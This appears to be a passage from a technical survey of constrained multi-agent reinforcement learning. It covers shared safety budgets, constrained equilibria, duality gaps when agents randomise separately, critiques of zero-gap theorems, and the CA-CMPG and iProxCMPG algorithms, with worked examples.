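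Limits that must hold with certainty are hard even for one agent. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a budget that an agent's running total of costs may never exceed. It proves that even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. If the limit applies only to expected cost, a feasible policy can be found with a linear programme. One way to handle the strict limit is to add the agent's total cost so far to its state. In a group with a common budget, each agent would then need to know the costs all the others had incurred.

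Designers must also decide whether the limit applies during learning. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, aim for policies that meet the limits after every update. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow some violation during learning. They study two competing players with a common budget and prove that the total violation over $T$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt T$. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on the average violation per episode is therefore a tenth of what it was. Their measure also lets episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it, which makes sense for limits on spending but not for limits on collisions.

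### Constrained Nash equilibrium

In an ordinary game, the other agents' policies affect how good each of an agent's options is. Under a coupled constraint, they also affect which options it has. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of feasible joint policies. When the others use $\pi_{-i}$, agent $i$ can choose only from

$$\mathcal F_i(\pi_{-i})=\{\pi_i:(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\in\mathcal F\}.$$

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ such that

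$$J_i(\pi^*)\ge J_i(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i\in\mathcal F_i(\pi^*_{-i}).$$

Alatur and colleagues use this definition and give collision avoidance at an intersection as an example of a coupled constraint. Suppose robots 1 and 2 decide independently whether to enter an intersection, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They collide if both enter, and the collision probability may not exceed 0.1, so $pq\le0.1$. Robot 1 may enter up to 50% of the time if robot 2 enters 20% of the time, but at most 20% of the time if robot 2 raises its rate to 50%.

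If each robot's only goal is to enter as often as it can, every pair of policies with $pq=0.1$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium. At one extreme, robot 1 always enters and robot 2 enters 10% of the time, and at the other the roles are reversed. The equilibrium condition therefore does not determine which robot gives way.

A changing set of options is harder to learn with than a changing reward. V-learning handles the other agents by treating its rewards as if an opponent could change them at will. Ding and colleagues point to a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that rules out a similar approach to constraints. If the constraint can change arbitrarily between episodes, no algorithm can guarantee that both its average violation and its average reward shortfall against the best fixed policy shrink to zero. This is a worst case, and the other learners are not adversaries, but an agent that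 knows nothing about how they learn cannot rule it out.

### When such an equilibrium exists

Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists in games with finitely many states and actions, under a version of Slater's condition. This condition requires that, whatever policies the other agents use, each agent has a policy that keeps its own costs strictly within its limits. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) describes this as the usual form of the condition for constrained games, and *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) states it for any number of players. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) notes that the theorem also requires irreducibility if the limits apply to long-run average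 costs. Irreducibility roughly means that the game can always get from any state to any other.

*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) proves a related theorem for agents that see only their own states and past actions. Each agent controls its own state, and the agents affect one another only through their costs. Once the others' policies are fixed, an agent faces a single-agent constrained problem, which it can solve as a linear programme. A fixed-point theorem then shows that there is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others', provided that best responses do not jump when the others' policies change slightly.

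Slater's condition prevents such jumps. Suppose the junction had a collision limit of zero. Robot 1 could always enter if robot 2 never did, but would have to stay out if robot 2 entered even once in a million rounds. Its best response jumps from 1 to 0, and the condition fails because no policy has a collision probability strictly below zero. With a limit of 0.1, staying out is strictly safe whatever the other robot does. That satisfies even the stronger condition in the 2008 theorem, which requires each agent to have a single policy that is safe by a fixed margin against any behaviour by the others.

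Many shared budgets fail both conditions. If nine out of ten agents can exceed a cap by themselves, the tenth has no safe reply when they do. Alatur and colleagues take another route for Markov potential games, showing that any policy with the highest potential among feasible joint policies is a constrained Nash equilibrium, since a profitable switch to another feasible policy would raise the potential. In a finite game, such a policy exists as long as at least one joint policy is feasible. But solving for the maximum directly becomes intractable as the number of agents grows.

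The two research groups also define equilibrium slightly differently. Altman and colleagues let a deviating agent ignore limits that belong only to others, whereas Alatur and colleagues require it to satisfy every agent's limits. The definitions are equivalent when all agents share the same limits.

It is harder to prove that an equilibrium exists when states are continuous, as robot positions are. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove it for games in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are each a sum of separate contributions from the players. Two robots moving at the same time generally do not meet this condition, because the probability of their next joint position depends on the combination of both moves.

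### The four premises

An equilibrium may exist without separate learners being able to reach it safely. The argument that safety makes their task harder rests on four premises:

1. An agent cannot tell from local information whether the group is within its limit.
2. Steps that are safe for each agent alone can be unsafe together.
3. A violation does not show who caused it.
4. Agents can recover from a temporary mistake in reward, but a violation during learning is itself the harm.

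Each of these can hold without the others, and they do not all apply to every limit.

### Judging a joint limit from local information

The distance between two drones is a weak example of this premise, because a drone with a range sensor can measure it. In Garg and colleagues' formal version, the safe distance is shorter than the sensing range, so each drone can detect a neighbour before it comes too close.

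A better example is a fleet of drones that must stay connected by radio. Suppose one drone can reach two neighbours. If the fleet forms a ring, the drone can drop either link and the network stays connected. If the fleet forms a line, dropping either link cuts the network in two. The drone sees two neighbours in both cases, so it needs information from further away to know whether a move is safe.

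Algorithms described as decentralised often assume that agents have such information. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) points out that existing decentralised methods assume access to the global state. It adds that an earlier constrained method that uses information from local neighbourhoods still requires every agent to know the global Lagrange multipliers.

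Broadcasting the group's total cost would be enough for some shared budgets, but agents would receive it only after acting, and it could reveal private information. The 2008 existence theorem assumes that players do not observe their own costs, because a player could use its costs to estimate the other players' states and actions.

### Steps that are safe alone but not together

Gu, Kuba and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. The same problem arises when ten agents draw power from a supply with a total cap of 10. Each uses 0.9, so the total is 9, and a meter they can all read shows slack of 1. Each agent then decides to use 0.5 more. This would be safe if only one agent did it, since the total would be 9.5, but all ten do it at once and the total rises to 14.

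Local information is not the problem here, because every agent knows the total exactly. The agents exceed the cap because all ten treat the same slack as their own. Without communication, the largest increase that all of them can safely make is an equal share of the slack, or 0.1 each. With $n$ agents and total slack $\sigma$, the guaranteed safe step is

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}.$$

If the slack stays at 1, a hundred agents can add only 0.01 each. If the cap grows with the group so that the slack is always 0.1 per agent, the safe step stays at 0.1. The $1/n$ rule therefore shrinks each agent's step only when the slack does not grow with the group. In both cases, an agent may use only $1/n$ of the slack it sees.

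That caution is wasteful when the agents' needs differ. Suppose only one of the ten needs more power, but none of them knows this. It can take a tenth of the remaining slack in each round, so it needs 22 rounds to take 90% of the slack. In a group of a hundred, it would need 230. If it knew that the others would not increase their use, it could take all the slack at once.

In the power example, each agent has the same effect on the total whatever the others do, but at the junction, the effect of one robot's policy depends on the other's. If both robots start by entering 20% of the time and each moves to the 50% that the other's current policy allows, the collision probability rises from 4% to 25%. If both start by never entering, each learns from experience that entering carries no risk. This is the moving-target problem from independent learning, applied to a cost instead of a reward.

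### Who caused the violation?

One natural test is whether the violation would have happened without a particular agent's step. At the junction, either car could have prevented the collision by waiting, so both are fully to blame under this test. In the power example, if any one agent had not increased its use, the total would still have been 13.5, which is over the cap, so no agent is to blame.

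*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates why this matters with three robots carrying a large payload towards an obstacle. To get past it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive equal blame for hitting the obstacle, their corrections conflict and they deadlock.

Their method assigns blame by influence. It measures the worst violation so far in an episode, such as how far the payload has come inside the safety margin, and charges the team only when this gets worse. If the worst violation grows by $\Delta c_t$ at time $t$, agent $i$ is charged

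$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $z_{i,t}$ measures how strongly a small change in agent $i$'s action would affect the episode's worst violation, including through delayed effects. Suppose the violation grows by 0.3 and the three influences are 6, 2 and 2. The charges are then 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18. Their average is still 0.3, and the Lagrange multiplier continues to follow the team's cost, so the method changes only who pays.

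In simulated transport tasks, the method's rate of safe successes was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. In traffic control, it delivered 50% to 68% more throughput. It needs centralised training and a differentiable model of how actions change the joint state, so independent learners could not use it. It also measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pushed hard away from the obstacle could receive as large a penalty as one that pushed towards it.

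An independent policy gradient learner that receives the whole group's cost still gets the right gradient on average, because costs that do not depend on its actions average out, but those costs add noise. If ten agents contribute independent costs of similar variability, each needs roughly ten times as many episodes to estimate its own effect as accurately as it could from its own cost alone. Teams with a shared reward already have this problem, and a shared limit introduces it even when agents have separate rewards.

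Knowing which agent caused a violation also doesn't settle which agent should change its behavior. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) notes that methods usually split the penalty for a shared constraint equally, and proposes learning each agent's share instead. It shows that changing the shares can change the group's welfare even when total cost stays at the limit. For example, if one agent earns a reward of 3 from each unit of power and another earns 1, the total reward from 10 units can be anything from 10 to 30, depending on how much each agent cuts back.

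### Harm done while learning

Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as covering both training and deployment, and they note that exceeding a torque limit even once can irreversibly damage a robot. This applies to a single learner too. In a group, learners that would eventually settle at the limit can also exceed it many times before they do.

The power example shows how large the difference is. Suppose that in every round each agent closes a fraction $k$ of the gap it sees between the total use $u$ and the cap. As long as no agent's use reaches zero,

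$$u_{t+1}-10=(1-nk)(u_t-10).$$

The total converges to 10 if $k$ is below $2/n$, but it stays under the cap throughout only if $k$ is at most $1/n$. With ten agents and $k=0.15$, the total goes 9, 10.5, 9.75, 10.125, and so on. If exceeding the cap only reduced a reward, this overshoot would be a small temporary loss, but with a power supply it could trip the breaker in the second round. With $k=0.5$, as in the original example, the total would not settle at all. It would go from 9 to 14, then to 0, then to 50.

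Exploration is also riskier for a group than for a single agent. When ten agents each explore 5% of the time, a limit that any one of them can break by exploring is at risk about eight times as often as with one agent.

Training in a simulator removes this harm, because violations there hurt nobody. It helps only if the simulator is accurate and the agents stop learning once they are in use, because agents that keep learning in the field face the problem again.

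### Limits that split by agent

Most of these difficulties disappear if costs and dynamics separate. Suppose each agent's cost and next state depend only on its own state and action. The group's cost is then a sum,

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_i J_{c_i}(\pi_i),$$

and a planner can give each agent a quota $d_i$, with the quotas adding up to the group's limit $d$. If every agent stays within its quota, the group stays within its limit. Each agent can check its own cost, no combination of individually safe steps is unsafe, and any violation shows who exceeded their quota. What remains is the single-agent problem of staying safe while learning. The rewards may still depend on what everyone does, so the environment can still be non-stationary, but each agent's set of feasible policies no longer moves.

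Without the quotas, agents with separate costs and dynamics can still limit each other. In the game that Ding and colleagues study, each player controls its own state and consumption, but their combined consumption must stay within one budget, so what one player uses limits what the other can use. Quotas remove this dependence, but whatever an agent leaves unused is wasted.

Separate costs are also not enough if agents affect one another's surroundings. Gu, Kuba and colleagues give each agent its own costs, which depend on the shared state and that agent's action. They note that a car running a red light can disrupt traffic in a way that endangers others later. To control such effects, they bound how much an agent's cost can rise when all the agents update their policies. The bound is the estimated effect of the agent's own policy change plus a constant times the combined size of all the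 agents' changes. They conclude that if all the changes are small enough, each agent can learn a better policy by considering only its own estimated rewards and costs.

The bound does not hold in general, because its constant depends only on how much the agent's own actions affect its cost. If a car's risk depends entirely on whether another driver runs the light, the car's own actions don't affect that risk, so both added terms are zero. The bound then implies that the car's risk cannot rise, even if the other driver starts running the light more often. A valid guarantee would also need to limit the effect of other agents' actions.

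Feng, Dorothy and Fu observe that earlier work on safe multi-agent learning focused on constraints imposed on each agent individually. Some of those constraints really do separate, but several common safety limits do not:

| Limit | Does it split by agent? |
|---|---|
| Motor torque or drone altitude | Yes, if other agents cannot push the machine off course |
| A phone's average transmission power | Yes, although interference from other phones still affects its data rate |
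| A shared power or spending budget | Only after someone sets quotas |
| Each car's own risk in traffic | No, because other cars change the situations it meets |
| Distance between robots | Only if each has its own reserved space or time |
| Clearance of a jointly carried payload | No, because its position depends on every robot's push |
| A connected radio network | Not in general, because the effect of losing a link depends on the other links |

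Designers can sometimes divide a group's limit into a separate limit for each agent by making it stricter. For instance, they can give each drone its own altitude band, but the other drones can then no longer use that airspace. At the junction, they could set the same maximum entry rate for both robots. That rate could be at most 31.6%, since $0.316^2\approx0.1$, and the robots would then make about 0.63 entries per round together. If one robot always entered and the other entered 10% of the time, they would make 1.1 entries per round with the same probability of a collision.

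## Why pricing a constraint can fail when agents randomise separately

A Lagrange multiplier seems to be an easy way to impose a shared limit on separate learners. Each agent receives the multiplier as a price and subtracts the priced cost from its own reward, so the learning problem no longer has a separate constraint. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this method for cooperative games. The method seems especially well suited to Markov potential games. Alatur and colleagues show that subtracting the same priced cost from every agent's reward leaves a Markov potential game, so algorithms for unconstrained games still apply at any fixed price.

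Pricing a constraint can fail when several agents randomise separately. The duality gap is zero with one agent, but with several such agents it can be positive, and the policy that is best at the right price can be unsafe.

### A two-by-two counterexample

Alatur and colleagues prove this with a game that has one state, two agents and two actions each. Both agents receive the same reward, and the expected cost may not exceed ½:

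| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Suppose agents 1 and 2 play action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If they randomise separately, the expected reward is $3-p-q+3pq$ and the expected cost is $pq$.

For any given cost $pq=m$, the reward is highest when $p+q$ is smallest, which means $p=q=\sqrt m$ and the reward is $3-2\sqrt m+3m$. This starts at 3 when $m=0$, falls, then rises to its highest permitted value at $m=\tfrac12$. The best product policy therefore has each agent play action 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$, giving a reward of about 3.09.

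Now put a price $\lambda$ on the cost. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L=3-p-q+(3-\lambda)\,pq+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

This expression is linear in $p$ when $q$ is fixed, and linear in $q$ when $p$ is fixed, so some pair of deterministic policies always attains the maximum. If both agents play action 1, the value is $3+\lambda/2$. If both play action 2, it is $4-\lambda/2$. Mismatched actions give $2+\lambda/2$, which is always less than $3+\lambda/2$. The larger of the first two values is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where both equal 3.5, so the dual value is 3.5 and the gap is about 0.41.

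At that price, an algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian may return either pair. One is safe and earns 3, while the other earns 4 at twice the permitted cost. The algorithm does not return the best product policy at any price. That policy uses up the limit exactly, so its Lagrangian value is 3.09 at every price, and the maximum is never below 3.5.

### What a shared coin is worth

Suppose both agents see the same coin, and both play action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. They earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of ½, and no joint controller could earn more within the limit. If each agent instead plays action 2 independently with probability 0.71, they still play it together half the time. But in 41% of rounds their actions differ, and they earn 2 instead of the 3 they would earn by both playing action 1. This accounts for the whole difference in average earnings between separate randomisation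 and the shared coin.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an argument that extends this to cooperative games in general. Once the price is fixed there is no constraint left, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Agents can carry out a deterministic policy separately, since it contains no randomness to coordinate. The dual value is therefore the same with or without a shared signal. For a joint controller, the dual value equals the best feasible reward. It follows that

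$$\text{duality gap}=\text{best reward with a shared signal}-\text{best reward without one}.$$

In one example, two agents get a reward of 1 whenever they choose the same one of two sites, and they must meet at each site in at least one round in 16. With a shared signal, they can meet in every round. Without one, they do best when each chooses the less favoured site a quarter of the time. They then meet there in exactly 1/16 of rounds, meet at the other site in 9/16, and miss each other in the remaining 6/16, so randomising separately reduces their reward by three eighths.

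Agents can share a random signal without communicating while they act if they store the same random seed beforehand and use it to generate the same sequence of coin tosses. Even this small amount of coordination means their joint policy is no longer a product policy.

### Why separate policies leave a gap

The single-agent proof of zero gap depends on averaging occupancy measures. Chen, Huang and Zhou show why this fails with several agents. An occupancy measure $x$ comes from a product policy only if, for every agent $i$, state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf a=(a_i,a_{-i})$,

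$$x(s,\mathbf a)\sum_{\mathbf a'}x(s,\mathbf a')=\Big(\sum_{a_i'}x(s,a_i',a_{-i})\Big)\Big(\sum_{a_{-i}'}x(s,a_i,a_{-i}')\Big).$$

This is the usual test for independence, written in terms of visits. In the two-by-two game it reduces to

$$x(1,1)\,x(2,2)=x(1,2)\,x(2,1).$$

Always playing (1,1) and always playing (2,2) both pass, since both sides are zero in each case. Their average is the shared coin, which fails because the left side is ¼ and the right side is 0. So the set of product policies is not convex, and the proof no longer applies.

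Combining a safety limit with separate randomisation also makes the problem harder to solve than either does alone. If the agents can randomise jointly, the constrained team solves the same linear programme as a joint controller. If there is no safety limit, value iteration finds a deterministic optimal policy, which is automatically a product policy. When the team must satisfy a safety limit and randomise separately, the problem has quadratic equality constraints, and Chen, Huang and Zhou know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

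The gap need not be large, though. The linear programme for a joint controller has one equation per state and one inequality per limit, so it has an optimal solution with few nonzero entries. With a single safety limit, some optimal joint policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two joint actions. If those two differ in only one agent's action, that agent can do all the randomising and the gap is zero. In the two-by-two game they differ in both agents' actions, so one agent cannot do all the randomising.

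### What separate learners do with the price

Pricing can also fail because duality theory assumes that the Lagrangian is maximised at each price, while independent learners may only reach an equilibrium of the priced game, which need not maximise it. Alatur and colleagues do not follow the learning process, but it is easy to work out by hand for their game.

Suppose both agents start by playing action 2, the price $\lambda$ starts at 0, and its step size is 0.01. The cost is 1 and the limit is ½, so each update raises the price by 0.005. While both play action 2, each receives a priced reward of $4-\lambda$. An agent that switches alone receives 2, so neither switches until the price passes 2. That takes about 400 updates, and the policy breaks the limit throughout. A joint controller would have switched to (1,1) when the price passed 1, after about 200 updates.

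When the price is above 2, action 1 is better for each agent whatever the other does. If the price moves slowly relative to the policies, both agents settle on action 1. The cost is then zero and the price falls towards 0, but both agents keep choosing action 1 because an agent that switched to action 2 alone would earn 2 instead of 3. This outcome is safe, but its reward of 3 is below both the 3.09 that separate policies can achieve and the 3.5 available with a shared coin.

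The bad start is plausible. When the price is zero, action 2 is the better reply if the other agent plays it more than a third of the time, so agents that begin by choosing at random move to the unsafe pair first.

Updating the price faster or slower does not make the best product policy stable. At a price of about 1.59, each agent is indifferent between its actions if the other plays action 2 with probability 0.71. But if one agent drifts towards action 2, that action becomes more attractive to the other agent, which then drifts the same way. For small gradient steps, a calculation near this price and policy shows that such deviations grow however fast the price updates relative to the policies.

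### Doing without a price

Chen, Huang and Zhou also propose a method with no multiplier. Methods that adjust policies and prices together are called primal-dual, and this one is called primal because it works on the policies alone. At each update the agents, which communicate over a network, estimate whether any limit is violated by more than a set tolerance. If one is, all of them change their policies to reduce that violation. Otherwise they change them to increase reward. Each agent applies

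$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a_i|s)\propto\pi_i^{t}(a_i|s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,Q_i(s,a_i)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $Q_i$ is the value of agent $i$'s action for whichever goal is current, averaged over the others' actions.

On the two-site example, the primal method works better than pricing. With both prices at zero, the primal-dual method has the agents always meet at one site. The other site's price then rises, and the agents switch to always meeting there. They keep alternating in this way, and every policy along the way breaks one of the two limits. In simulation, the primal method met both limits after about 2,500 updates and ended close to the best product policy.

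In a second example, the primal-dual method instead does better than the primal method. The agents now earn a reward only for meeting at site A, but the limit requires them to meet at either site in at least 90% of rounds. Always meeting at A is optimal and safe, and the primal-dual method finds this solution in one update because maximising the reward satisfies the limit without a penalty. Suppose the primal method starts with agent 1 choosing A 20% of the time and agent 2 choosing it 80% of the time. Each agent moves towards the site the other has been favouring, at the same rate. Both approach choosing A half the time, which makes them meet in only half the rounds. Because the limit stays violated, the method never starts improving the reward. This failure depends on the two starting probabilities adding up to 1, and a slight imbalance would prevent it.

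The primal method's guarantee has its own error term, the advantage gap, which measures how far the effect of agents changing actions together can differ from the sum of the effects of each changing alone. In the two-by-two game, moving from (1,1) to (2,2) raises the reward by 1. Each agent's move alone lowers it by 1, so the separate effects add up to −2. The difference of 3 is larger than the range of rewards in the game, so the guarantee is vacuous there. The guarantee is informative when the agents' separate effects nearly add up to the joint effect, and Chen, Huang and Zhou recommend the primal method for such games.

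### Two claims of zero gap

Some published theorems appear to contradict the counterexample. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) states that the gap is zero for cooperative teams with private observations, and specifies that the agents have no common randomness. Its companion paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), states the same theorem and bases a training scheme on it.

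The two-by-two game satisfies the theorem's assumptions if the agents play it once and all later rewards and costs are zero. Its gap is still 0.41, so the theorem cannot be right as stated. The problem lies in how the proof averages policies. There are two ways to average "both always play 1" and "both always play 2":

- *Together.* One coin selects the pair of policies. The result earns the average reward, 3.5, at the average cost, but it is not a product policy.
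- *Agent by agent.* Each agent tosses its own coin. The result is a product policy, but it earns 2.75 at a cost of ¼, and neither figure is the average.

The proof needs a way of averaging product policies that gives another product policy and also averages their values, but neither of these does both. The proof works if the team can use a shared random signal at the start to choose its whole joint policy, but the training scheme rules this out. It models the team through an imaginary coordinator who gives each agent a rule for acting, and it forbids the coordinator to choose among rules at random so that the agents' policies stay separate. Khan and Subramanian warn that even at the right price, the policy their planning method finds may break the constraints.

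*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) claims zero gap when the group's cost satisfies the version of Slater's condition used for constrained games. The two-by-two game meets this condition, since either agent can bring the cost to zero by playing action 1, whatever the other does. However, the proof assumes that the outcomes of separate policies form a convex set, which is false in this game. Slater's condition guarantees that the cost can be kept strictly below its limit, but it does not make that set convex.

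The paper's test for the condition solves a zero-sum game for each agent, in which that agent tries to keep the cost down and all the others, merged into one opponent, try to push it up. If every agent can hold the cost strictly below the limit, the condition holds.

### Correlated equilibria under constraints

Another approach is to allow the shared signal and aim for a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its action even after seeing its own recommendation. This is stricter than the coarse correlated equilibrium described earlier. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) extends the concept to games with constraints, where the joint policy must be feasible and no agent can gain by a change that keeps it feasible. The shared coin in the two-by-two game qualifies. An agent told to play 1 would get 2 instead of 3 by disobeying,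 and one told to play 2 would get 2 instead of 4.

Under constraints, the definition has to cover random changes as well as deterministic ones. The robot from the first section earns 1 on the fast route and may use it at most half the time. If it always takes the slow route, its only deterministic change is to always take the fast route, which is infeasible. A test limited to deterministic changes would therefore find no improvement, even though switching to the fast route half the time is feasible and earns 0.5. Chen, Ma and Zhou prove that testing deterministic changes is enough when there are no constraints.

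*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives an earlier definition, which applies correlated equilibrium to the priced game, with a referee drawing the actions. Chen, Ma and Zhou object that such an equilibrium need not satisfy the original constraints. In the two-by-two game, for example, always playing (2,2) is an equilibrium at a price of 1 but violates the original constraints.

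The paper's theorem of zero duality gap is compatible with the counterexample because it covers only what one agent could gain by changing its own actions, within its limits, while the other agents' policies stay fixed. At the best product policy of the two-by-two game, each agent's problem has zero gap at a price of 1.59, but the team's problem still has a gap of 0.41. So the theorem supports a search for equilibria, but it does not show that prices will lead a team to its best feasible policy.

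The algorithm repeatedly finds a correlated equilibrium of the priced game and then adjusts each agent's prices. If it finds the equilibrium with V-learning, the decentralised method described earlier, the bound on the data needed is of order $H^9SA^2/\epsilon^4$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions any one agent has, and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. Without constraints, V-learning's bound is of order $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 16 with constraints and by 4 without them, but neither bound grows with the number of joint actions.

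### Drawing one policy from many

The primal-dual methods of Feng, Dorothy and Fu and of both Chen papers return a policy drawn at random from all the policies they compute, rather than the last one, and this matters a great deal for safety.

If the inner step always finds the best priced policy in the two-by-two game, the price rises to 1 and stays near it. After that, the inner step returns (1,1) about half the time and (2,2) the other half. If both agents choose between these policies using the same random draw, this is equivalent to the shared coin, and they get an average reward of 3.5 at an average cost of ½. If they draw separately, their average reward is 2.75. If the team draws once and keeps that policy permanently, it has an even chance of incurring twice the permitted cost.

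All three papers state a stronger guarantee than this allows. They bound the expected violation of the drawn policy, counting a safe policy as zero violation so that safe policies cannot offset unsafe ones. Chen, Ma and Zhou, like Feng and colleagues, state that this expected violation shrinks to zero as the number of updates grows and the inner step becomes exact. Chen, Huang and Zhou state that it shrinks to a level set by the duality gap, which is zero for a single agent.

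The single-robot example shows that such a bound cannot hold in general. The price stays near 1, and the best policy switches between always fast and always slow. Half the policies exceed the limit by 0.5, so the expected violation stays near 0.25 however long the method runs. The proofs by Chen, Huang and Zhou and by Feng and colleagues derive an inequality for one fixed multiplier but then choose a different multiplier at each update. The price updates do control the average cost over all the policies, as long as the price stays bounded. That is enough if the team only has to meet its budget on average over many runs, provided that it keeps drawing new policies and all its members use the same draw.

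### A clock instead of a coin

Agents that face the same choice repeatedly can also coordinate by time. If both play action 1 on even steps and action 2 on odd steps, they match every time without randomising. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start at step 0, the action-2 steps carry 47% of the total weight, so the discounted average reward is about 3.47 and the cost 0.47. For any discount factor of at least ½, some schedule brings the cost to exactly ½ and the reward to 3.5. These schedules are product policies, but they are nonstationary, meaning they depend on the time as well as the state. The 0.41 found for the repeated game is therefore the gap for stationary policies.

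A price that keeps changing while the agents act can also serve as a common signal, if every agent sees it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method for one agent includes the current price, or multiplier, in the agent's state. In a team, both agents would play action 2 when the multiplier is below 1 and action 1 when it is above. Someone would have to measure the group's cost and broadcast the result, and the agents would have to learn together when to switch. The independent learners described above would not learn this, because they stay at action 1 when the price falls.

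An alternating schedule doesn't help with a choice that comes up only once in each run, as in the version of the game that contradicts Khan and Subramanian's theorem. It also requires the agents' clocks to agree. If one clock is a step behind the other, the agents choose different actions every time. They stay within the limit but earn only 2 per step, the lowest reward in the game.

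## Independent algorithms that respect a shared constraint

Penalizing violations of a shared limit can leave separate learners with an unsafe or poor policy. Two algorithms for Markov potential games avoid this by handling the limit directly, and both have convergence proofs. Agents take turns learning in CA-CMPG, while in iProxCMPG they all learn at once, as independent learners.

### Taking turns

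Alatur and colleagues' algorithm CA-CMPG (coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games) starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent finds its best policy that satisfies the limit while the others' policies stay fixed. Only the agent with the largest gain then switches. Learning stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount.

Because the other agents' policies stay fixed, the agent that is learning faces an ordinary single-agent constrained problem, which standard methods can solve. Taking turns also prevents two agents from both using the same slack. At the junction with a collision limit of 10%, two robots that each enter 20% of the time can no longer both jump to 50%. One robot moves to 50%, and the other must then stay at 20%.

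Each switch raises one agent's reward by more than $\epsilon/2$, and so raises the potential by the same amount. With $n$ agents, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$ in total. The algorithm therefore stops within $2nH/\epsilon$ rounds, or 2,000 rounds for ten agents, ten steps and $\epsilon=0.1$.

Every policy during learning must be feasible. If one agent's solver overshoots the limit even slightly, the group can get stuck at an infeasible policy. The equilibrium the agents reach may also be suboptimal. In the two-by-two game from the previous section, agents that both start by playing action 1 stop immediately with a reward of 3, although separate policies can earn 3.09.

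In one test, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid, and a constraint limited them to an average of 0.1 collisions per run. They started with no collisions and ended at an equilibrium with a collision rate close to the limit.

### A step that leaves some slack

Jordan and colleagues wanted an algorithm that needs no turns. Their iProxCMPG has an outer loop that defines a cautious step for the whole group and an inner loop in which the agents carry it out separately. From the current joint policy $\pi^{(t)}$, the ideal outer step solves

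$$\max_{\pi}\;\Phi(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\big\|\pi-\pi^{(t)}\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\big\|\pi-\pi^{(t)}\big\|^2+\beta\le d.$$

$\Phi$ is the potential, $J_c$ the expected shared cost, $d$ its limit and $\beta$ a small safety margin. The squared distance from the current policy appears in both the objective, where it discourages large moves, and the constraint, where it requires larger moves to leave more slack. The update is called a proximal step because it keeps the new policy near the current one.

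The squared distance is added because the curvature of $\Phi$ and $J_c$ could trap a gradient method at a poor point. For small enough $\eta$, the squared distance outweighs that curvature, so each outer step has exactly one solution, which gradient steps can find.

Suppose both robots at the junction start with a 20% probability of entering, each maximizes how often it enters, and $\beta$ is negligible. With $\eta=\tfrac12$ and distance measured in entry probabilities, the first step raises both probabilities to 29% and the second to 31%. The probability of a collision rises from 4% to 8.4% and then 9.9%, which is still below the limit. The two probabilities stay equal only if they start equal. If one robot starts with a slightly higher probability, the gap grows with every step, and learning moves towards an equilibrium in which that robot always enters and the other rarely does.

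### Switching between reward and cost

No agent can solve the outer problem alone, since none of them knows $\Phi$ or the joint policy. The inner loop approximates the solution with $K$ small steps that all the agents take at the same time. Before each step they play a batch of episodes, and each agent estimates the shared cost $\hat J_c$ and the gradients for its own policy. Agent $i$ then updates

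$$\pi_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\mathrm{Proj}\Big[\pi_i+\nu_k\Big(\nabla_{\pi_i}V^i-\frac1\eta\big(\pi_i-\pi_i^{(t)}\big)\Big)\Big]&\text{if }\hat J_c\le d-\beta+\delta_k,\\[4pt]\mathrm{Proj}\Big[\pi_i-\nu_k\Big(\nabla_{\pi_i}J_c+\frac1\eta\big(\pi_i-\pi_i^{(t)}\big)\Big)\Big]&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent updates its policy to increase its own reward if the cost looks acceptable, and to reduce the shared cost otherwise. In both cases, the last term pulls the policy back towards where it was at the start of the outer step. The step size is $\nu_k$, and $\delta_k$ is a tolerance that shrinks over the inner loop.

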